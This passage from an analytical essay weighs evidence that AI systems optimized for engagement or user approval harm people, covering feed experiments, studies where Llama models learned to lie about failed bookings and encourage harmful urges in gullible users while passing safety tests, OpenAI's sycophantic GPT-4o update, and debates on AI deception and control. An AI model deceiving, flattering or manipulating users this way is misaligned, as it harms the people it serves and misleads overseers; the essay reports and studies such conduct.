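Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If a treatment does nothing, testing ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive ($1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). The Challenge's organizers registered ten main outcomes in advance. A simple correction divides the threshold by ten, from 0.05 to 0.005. The fall in polarization has a p-value of about 0.02, so it wouldn't pass, but the worsening of people's experience would.

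That correction is probably too strict for polarization, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce it and all five estimates point in the same direction. Even so, it leaves the evidence for the Challenge's main benefit weaker than the evidence for its main drawback. Gauthier and colleagues dealt with the same problem by combining their policy questions into one index, and that result is more robust.

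### Effects that spread beyond the participants

All four experiments randomized individuals, so, like a platform's own A/B tests, they miss effects that spread from one user to another. If a calmer feed makes Ana less likely to share an angry post, her friend Ben is less likely to see it, even if he is in the control group. The experiment doesn't count the benefit to Ben, and that benefit also shrinks the measured difference between the groups. CHAI's team expects such effects to help, citing earlier research in which less polarized people liked and shared less polarizing posts.

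One solution is to randomize whole communities. This requires more people, because members of a community resemble each other and each additional person adds less information. If $N$ people live in communities of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike neighbors are (from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical), the study is only as informative as one with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated people. Take 10,000 people in 100 towns, with $\rho = 0.02$. They count as about 3,400, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, without using people's earlier answers, rises from 0.056 SD to 0.097. That is more than three times the effect the Challenge found. It would also require nearly everyone in half the towns to use the new feed, which only a platform could arrange.

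Even that wouldn't show how ranking affects what politicians and publishers post, because they write for the whole country. Clementson's November 2026 commentary describes engagement-based ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages. People who post learn which ones spread, and over time the supply of posts changes for everyone, including those with a chronological feed. He offers no new data, but the European parties described the same process when they told Facebook that its 2018 change had pushed them toward attacks. Gauthier's experiment may also have captured a small part of this process, since the conservative activists whom the algorithm led people to follow gained a bigger audience for what they were already posting.

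The same process could strengthen or undermine an invented ranking. If every platform rewarded bridging posts, politicians might become more constructive, as the Challenge's organizers hope, but they might also learn to imitate whatever the software measures. The organizers dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it had mostly learned to detect long comments. Nobody had a reason to exploit that mistake in an experiment with a few thousand readers, but if a platform had ranked everyone's comments this way, people would soon have started writing longer ones.

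## Language models trained on user approval

A recommender chooses among posts that other people wrote, so it can change users only if suitable posts already exist. A chatbot writes its own replies and can fit each one to the person reading it. Its developer can also train it on that person's reaction, such as a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Language models therefore offer a more direct test of whether a system rewarded for users' approval learns to please them even when this harms them. The milder forms of this behavior are usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them.

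### Thumbs up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the first close test. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies as those users would. Training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the cycle began again with the updated model. The conversations covered four situations:

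| Situation | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Say it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act, such as trying smoking | Having done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
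| Politics | Agreement | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

The researchers wrote simulated users who rewarded bad behavior, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to behave badly. It is more informative that so few of these users were needed. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

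A developer watching average ratings would probably miss this. Suppose 98% of users approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 20% of the time, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice gets 78.8% approval, and giving each group the advice it prefers gets 80%. Groff had argued that a recommender wouldn't learn to change people because it would gain too little from doing so. The average gain is small here too, but the gain in each conversation where it arises is large, and the approval comes immediately, so a model easily learns the behavior in training.

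Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model hinted that the user might not want to go to New York in this weather instead of lying. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that remained.

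The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading a model's reasoning wasn't conclusive either. When the researchers let one of the trained models think before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

These results support the proxy claim, at least for simulated users, but are less relevant to the predictability claim. Williams and colleagues describe their models as exploiting users' existing weaknesses, not changing what users want. Training gave credit for only one or two turns of conversation. When the researchers extended this to as many as ten, harmful behavior didn't increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because the model benefits at the second turn from what it talked the user into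 at the first. But the researchers call that setup unrealistic, and the model in it changes the user's decision rather than their preferences.

Nobody has repeated the experiment on the public, for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others that used real evaluators. Models trained on people's ratings learned to convince them that wrong answers were right.

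### ChatGPT in April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI made a similar mistake with real users. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By April 27, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over the following day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, says the updated model was not only flattering users but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

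OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which include whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added another signal, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this signal and other changes, including those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test that separated the changes' effects, so the clicks are the most likely cause but unproven.

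OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". This resembles YouTube's experience with trashy videos, where a short test would have led to the wrong decision. The ChatGPT test needed more time too, but OpenAI says it also lacked the right measures.

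The episode is the best evidence from a deployed chatbot for the proxy claim. The signals that people gave while using the model favored a version that OpenAI withdrew within days, partly because of further user feedback. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the A/B results or asked the same people for their opinion a month later.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should penalize flattery that people get tired of. But a longer horizon also creates the incentive described in the formal models, because a chatbot could raise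 long-term satisfaction by making people easier to satisfy or more dependent on it.

### Writing to win an audience

Companies and politicians can also train models to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a simulated audience of 20 people compared two versions and chose one. The researchers trained the models on the winning versions and, in the runs described below, also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each version.

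| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem counted | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
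| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention a material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though the article's figure was at least 78. Populist language in campaign statements also rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

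The abstract makes gains in audience approval and increases in deception look more closely linked than they were in the experiments. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from Llama models trained in two different ways. The election figures mix results from Qwen and Llama. Only the social media figures come from a single run, in which Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell.

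Some of the differences are also tiny. Each test set had 1,024 items, so Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 pitches to 13, assuming one pitch per product. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce every change in the table except the two in social media disinformation, which go in opposite directions. But problems increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure that El and Zou examined, which suggests the general pattern is real.

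A test with human readers gives the simulated audience some credibility. People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation predicted. El and Zou didn't run this test on campaign statements or posts.

This experiment automates how politicians and publishers learn what spreads, so it bears more on the people who supply posts than on the ranking. It gives limited support to the amplification claim, because an audience's choices can favor inflammatory or false material even before a feed ranks anything. It also supports the proxy claim, to the extent that readers don't want the posts they choose to mislead them.

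### What flattery does to people

In simulations, researchers decide how users respond to flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people's responses in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first showed 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

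In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others talked to a version that disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In two related experiments with invented conflicts, neither a warmer tone nor saying that a human had written the reply significantly changed people's judgments.

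Because the comparison had no neutral chatbot, it can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live conversations, nobody knew the other person's side, so some participants may have been right to feel they had done nothing wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Everyone had some preference for taking their problems to friends and family, but on a seven-point scale this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) weaker among people with the sycophantic chatbot than among those with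 the neutral one. People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, by 0.20 SD, though they spent no less time with others.

These effects are larger than most of those from the feed experiments, and they come close to what the predictability claim describes. People became more inclined to use the product, which would benefit its maker. But under Groff's definition, they may only have learned that the chatbot was easy to talk to. The trial suggests that a developer could gain by making people more dependent, but this chatbot couldn't have learned to do that, because it followed fixed instructions and kept no memory between conversations.

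The evidence on dependence is mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot people used made no significant difference. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Sycophantic advice can correct people's first instincts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they decided alone. Of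 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery and use the information. When they made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't push them apart compared with no chatbot. Information may also explain why their results differ from Cheng's. A chatbot can have more information than the user about investing, but when someone describes a quarrel with a sister, it has only that person's account.

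This is modest evidence against extending the polarization claim to chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard models did not affect attitudes but more openly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

Studies have also reached different conclusions about how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like roughly the amount of agreement they already get, and GPT-4o's update may have exceeded that. If so, users stop rewarding flattery when it becomes too crude, but this wouldn't protect them from a model that gave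 each of them only as much flattery as they enjoyed.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Developers now have a better idea of where sycophancy comes from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, such as endorsing a false claim. It examined three datasets that developers use to train chatbots, in which people had compared pairs of replies. People chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. When a user made an unjustified moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so the amount of flattery in the data depends a lot on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them to judge.

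A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often becomes more pronounced after training on human preferences, and explains how flaws in the feedback can produce this. In the standard mathematical setup, if agreeing earns an extra reward $\delta$, training changes the odds of agreeing as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\delta/\beta}$$

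$\beta$ measures how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. In the dataset with the largest gap, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time; the rest were ties. If the reward reflected only this difference, $\delta$ would be about 0.35. With $\beta = 0.2$, a model that had agreed half the time would then agree about 85% of the time. Real training also rewards accuracy, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how training can turn a small gap in the data into a larger one in the model's behavior.

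Personalization affected chatbots' replies more than anything else Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. They gave 14 models messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different invented user also raised it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having information about the current user. This is awkward for OpenAI, which had promised more personalization as part of its response to the GPT-4o episode.

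Conlon and Schwardmann sent their experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is only weak evidence against the scaling claim, because companies have also been changing their targets, as OpenAI did in 2025. The comparison also covered only the first reply, while much of the public concern is about long conversations.

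### What the states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They sued under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of a reckless pursuit of profit (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits are also under way.

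OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT with stricter safeguards for teenagers.

The states suing OpenAI are extending a campaign that began with social media. Their suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They argue, much as states did about social media, that a company designed a product to hold people's attention and hid the risks.

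No court has ruled on these allegations, which conflict with OpenAI's description of the April 2025 sycophancy as an accident. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can decide to train on approval without wanting the flattery that results. Individual conversations may be enough to show that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice, but to show that training on approval was the cause, the states would need evidence from inside the company, such as how the same model behaved with and without that reward signal.

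## What the record can tell us about more capable systems

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes recommenders as "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with", and he is mainly concerned with far more capable machines. Other writers have drawn different lessons about advanced AI from recommenders, and some think there is little to learn from them. These arguments rest on different premises, so a finding that weakens one may not affect another.

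### From a simple algorithm to an intelligent one

Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. By that definition, a more intelligent machine with the wrong objective is better at achieving it. He cites recommenders as evidence that this is already happening, and argues that if "a few lines of code" could revive fascism, a really intelligent algorithm should do more harm.

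If feeds turn out to have had little effect on politics, the scaling claim loses this evidence but could still be true, because a target can be harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a strong one. In the earlier example of moderate and extreme items, manipulation is the better strategy for a system with a discount factor of 0.99 only if $0.99^k > 1/4$, where $k$ is the number of extreme items needed to change the user. If the user needs 300 items, the system does better to leave the user alone. If a more persuasive system could produce the same change with 30 items, $0.99^{30}$ would be about 0.74, and manipulation would be the better strategy. Both systems have the same target and time horizon, but tests of the weaker one would have found nothing wrong.

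In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Groff asked whether this was happening yet, but still thought that it "can and must happen in a sufficiently sophisticated system". Nobody knows, though, whether 30 messages of any kind could change a real person's tastes that much.

A more capable model is better at working out what people want. One platform's models predicted survey answers poorly, and stronger ones could presumably do better. Whether users benefit depends on whether the company ranks posts by those predictions. The scaling claim is about what happens when capability grows and the target stays fixed. Companies seldom keep the target fixed, so there is little direct evidence for or against the claim.

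Recommenders also owe much of their influence to their reach. Russell himself writes that they "aren't particularly intelligent" but affect the world because they directly influence billions of people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the models in a social media recommender sit among roughly a million lines of handwritten code. If a company replaced the model with a far more capable one, the app would still only rank posts. Kuaishou's reinforcement learning system, for example, could still set only eight ranking weights if it became more capable.

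More capable systems also have proxy objectives, but they can take a much wider range of actions than feeds can. A chatbot can write any text, and an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools, can send emails and run programs. We can learn little from feeds about how much worse a bad objective becomes when the system has that much freedom.

### Do recommenders plan?

Rohin Shah thinks the comparison fails at a more basic level. In a 2021 post, he wrote that AI alignment is centrally about a system that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in new situations. Recommenders don't do this, so he expected research on them to contribute little to alignment.

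Vendrov replied that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, then a small but growing share of all recommenders, could produce complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. He argued that they also constantly faced new situations, unlike programs in the toy environments that alignment researchers mostly used. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, and thought most reinforcement learning was better described as repeating whatever had worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero.

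A program can learn a sequence of steps by trial and error without ever working out where it leads, even when the sequence looks planned. For example, the simulated recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans built polarized left-wing users with right-wing posts before giving them left-wing ones. Researchers could test whether such a system plans by changing the simulated users so that opposing posts calmed them, then letting the system see a few examples of the new reaction. A system that only repeats what worked before would keep showing left-wing users right-wing posts first, even though this no longer worked, until further training corrected it. A system that plans would use the examples to work out a new strategy.

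The engineering papers support Vendrov on time horizons, since YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou all deployed systems that were rewarded for the later effects of their recommendations. The papers also support Shah on planning, since none of them describes a system working out what to do in a situation unlike those in its training. New videos are added to a feed every day, but the system's situation hardly changes, because there is still a user, a list of items and a response to record.

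Recommenders do not plan, so they provide no evidence about the scenarios that worry alignment researchers most, such as an AI that behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. The lack of planning matters less for the claim that optimizing a proxy can cause harm, because a system can optimize a bad target without planning. But planning could make an important difference to how much warning people get. A feed that drifts toward ragebait does so over many rounds of training and many launches, and someone may notice along the way, whereas a system that can plan may do something harmful the first time it has the opportunity.

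By 2026 people no longer had to rely on feeds for evidence about more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of AI, wrote in 2025 that leading models had already shown some deception and that tests for it were a standard part of safety evaluations. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. Such cases are much more direct evidence about whether capable AI acts against its developers' wishes than anything YouTube did in 2018.

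### Is the feed misaligned, or its owner?

Another objection is that feeds work as intended. When researchers reported that X favored posts that clashed with its users' values, online commenters in 2025 asked whether "misaligned" was the right word for a product that served its owner's aims, such as profit. Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that "acts against the intent of its developer or user", and a feed can serve one while acting against the intent of the other. If feeds do what their owners want, they are evidence about companies rather than about the difficulty of controlling machines, and the remedy is regulation or competition.

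In some of these cases, the system failed its owner as well as its users. YouTube didn't want the misleading thumbnails that came from ranking by clicks, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days. By contrast, Zuckerberg was reluctant to give reshares less weight across Facebook, putting the company's engagement measure ahead of fixing a problem that its own data scientists had found.

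Vendrov thought companies lacked good measures more than good intentions. He pointed out that Twitter had asked researchers for ways to measure the "health" of its conversations. He believed most companies would optimize for a well-tested measure of value to users, even at some expense to short-term growth. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views when it stopped optimizing for clicks, which supports him, but Facebook's handling of reshares doesn't. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised the measurement problem in a reply to Vendrov and Nixon's post. The engineer wrote that users would certainly choose Netflix's suggestions over random ones, but asked how anyone would measure alignment beyond that.

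One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested that capitalism is itself a superhuman misaligned optimizer. So far it has consisted of people, who need wages and buy things. If AI replaced most of them, there might be no market for human labor and no commercial reason to keep humans fed. In this view, corporate incentives are part of the danger from AI rather than an alternative explanation for it. Feeds provide no evidence for that scenario, because a platform still needs human viewers to earn money.

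Companies that build more advanced AI face the same commercial pressure to launch whatever does well in a short test. But a feed can't take control from the company that runs it, whereas in the scenarios Russell fears, the developer loses control along with everyone else. Better incentives would make a company want to avoid that outcome, but its engineers would still need to know how to prevent it.

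### Feeds as a place to test alignment methods

The case for using recommenders as a test bed doesn't require them to be harmful or to plan. Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies could use them to study, for example, how an AI system should explain its choices and which human biases distort feedback. Recommenders get feedback from millions of people about things those people care about, while alignment researchers in 2019 often worked in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, though they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

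The experiments in which people rank their feeds with sliders show what a test bed can offer. Before building them, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had to decide what counts as a value. An earlier project had listed more than 200,000 values, rights and duties, far too many for anyone to adjust. The team chose Schwartz's theory, partly because it aims to cover the full set of basic values and the tensions between them, and partly because researchers can ask about values in general terms and then apply the answers to a particular setting. The designer of a personal AI assistant would also have to decide what counts as a value. The experiment let researchers learn with little at stake, because a mistake only gave someone a dull feed for a few minutes.

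Shah described a failure that could also occur in both kinds of system. In his example, a company collects thousands of people's considered judgments about posts, as many as it can afford, and trains a model to imitate them. None of the judgments cover suicide. The model has learned that it's good to encourage people to do what they want, so it gives high scores to posts that encourage suicidal people to kill themselves. The problem is generalizing from too little feedback, and a method that fixed it in a feed might also help with chatbots.

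Shah advised anyone whose real interest is AGI to work on alignment directly, and that advice has become easier to follow. People now give chatbots plenty of feedback in ordinary language, and chatbots can do many things that feeds can't. Much of what made recommenders attractive for research in 2019 applies at least as well to chatbots.

The promise of fast feedback has also held up only in part. A platform learns within days whether a change gets more clicks, but clicks are only a proxy. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge took more than a year, and its estimate of the effect on polarization was still uncertain. Feeds may now be most useful to alignment researchers as a place to practice measuring slow effects on people. Chatbot developers could, for example, copy platforms' use of long-running holdout groups.

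Vendrov and Nixon worried most about alignment methods that stop working above some level of capability. If people came to see their feeds as empathetic and reliable, they might hand more decisions to AI just as those methods were about to fail. Success with a feed would therefore justify testing a method on more capable systems, but it wouldn't be enough reason to rely on the method in those systems.

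### The lesson that society acted too late

The analogy most familiar to politicians is about when to regulate. In a 2023 talk called "The A.I. Dilemma", transcribed by The Singju Post, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology described social media's "curation AI" as humanity's first contact with AI and the "creation AI" of language models as the second. They said humanity lost the first encounter because journalism, elections and children's social lives came to depend on the platforms, which then became very hard to regulate. They wanted rules for the new models before the same thing happened again. They set aside the possibility of AI escaping human control, though they called it a real concern.

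The idea had already reached Congress. Senators from both parties expressed it at a hearing on AI on May 16, 2023, according to Carlton and Neikrie (2023), in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*. (Carlton worked for Harris's organization.)

Harris and Raskin claim much more confidence about the harms than the experiments support. They blame an engagement-maximizing algorithm for harms including polarization and the "breakdown of democracy". In a later interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris called the AI behind social media "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". But the feeds kept doing what engineers had built them to do, and staff could change the weights at any time. "Rogue" wrongly suggests that the software had escaped its makers' control.

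The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier make a version of the argument that depends less on the algorithm. Their *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) lists five features that social media and AI share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Most people have learned to scroll past ads in search results, but they can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommended a product because it was good or because somebody paid. An assistant that has learned someone's habits is also hard to replace with a competitor's. None of this requires software that learns to change its users, so the argument could hold even if Russell was wrong about feeds.

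Sanders and Schneier think the biggest mistake with social media was not regulating it. For AI, they propose disclosure of training data, stronger antitrust enforcement, rules that let people move their data between services, and publicly owned AI tools. According to the Berkman Klein Center, they compared AI with social media again in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025), arguing that choices made that year might decide whether AI helped or harmed democracy.

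Narayanan and Kapoor agree that markets and regulators did badly with social media, but they don't think every technology follows the same course. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Tracing harm to a feed is extremely hard, and the research "remains inconclusive and contested". Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

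The record of recommender systems suggests where to expect trouble, which makes it more useful than a general warning about acting too late. If an agent deletes a company's database, the customer knows the same day and can sue, as with a car crash. A chatbot that makes people slightly lonelier over a year is more like a recommender feed, because nobody would notice the harm without a comparison group.

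The same distinction weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reassuring argument that a dangerously literal AI would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would go back to its designers. But early tests catch only failures that appear early. Feeds did well in the platforms' tests and spread to billions of people, and the flattering ChatGPT update looked good in OpenAI's evaluations.

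Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They do describe reinforcement learning that pursues a single objective over a long period as notorious for misalignment, and that design is close to what Russell described. In open-ended settings, they expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". This fits the recommenders, whose long-horizon versions produced small gains. But those systems could do little except choose posts or send notifications, so they are weak evidence about agents that can run programs. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

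Acting earlier on social media would also have required knowing what to do. When Meta gave people a chronological feed in 2020, they saw more material from untrustworthy sources and their political attitudes didn't measurably change, so a law against engagement-based ranking might not have helped, even if it might have seemed sensible in 2018. A law giving researchers access to platforms' data would have helped no matter who was right about the harms. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend transparency about AI, because it is useful whether or not superintelligence is a serious danger.

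### Lessons for forecasting

Russell was right that a system maximizing clicks over a long period can gain by changing people, but that didn't establish whether the political effect would be huge or too small to detect. For his forecast to come true, companies had to train systems with long horizons, the systems had to learn how to change people, the changes had to be political, and they had to be large compared with everything else that affects politics. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, all four together would have a 24% chance, so a forecast can be probably wrong even when each step in the argument for it is likely.

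Shah goes further, writing that on complicated social questions an armchair theory is "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts". A commenter called platforms' incentive to train attention-maximizing systems an obvious reason for concern. Shah replied that it was a reason to investigate, not to conclude that the problem was real. This seems too harsh on theory. Reasoning about incentives led people to expect angrier posts in engagement-ranked feeds, and audits found them. Such reasoning was much less reliable for predicting how those posts would affect a country.

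Broad social outcomes have too many causes for a guess about them to be reliable. Shah recounts a podcast in which the host told Harris that WhatsApp has no recommender yet has also had terrible consequences, so perhaps recommenders aren't the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and mentioned lynchings, which didn't answer the point. Asked why other countries weren't polarizing, he said that the feedback loop affects only countries that are already highly polarized. That could be true, but it would be more persuasive if he had named those countries in advance.

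Forecasters who insist on precision risk predicting something less important. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting question about when machines will match human intelligence, which defines success as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. The question has a clear answer, but we would learn little from it about whether AI could do anyone's job. Russell's "dissolution of the social contract" matters far more but is almost impossible to score. A forecaster could do better by separately predicting what the system will do, how people will respond and how much a wider outcome will change. If a prediction failed, we would then know which part of the theory was wrong.

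Shah also distrusts two kinds of apparent confirmation. People who study recommenders often entered the field because they already believed in the harms, so their agreement is weaker evidence. And when a company changes its product after public criticism, it may be responding only to how loud the criticism was. Both cautions apply to advanced AI, where many safety researchers chose their work because they were worried, and many of the people offering reassurance work for companies that sell AI.

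Even so, it isn't safe to assume that a feared effect will stay small. Russell tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. The next day, after reading about the speech, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists could then look for a threshold, since a chain reaction keeps going only if each split atom splits at least one more on average. For manipulation, one such threshold would be the number of messages it takes to change what a person wants, which researchers have not yet measured.
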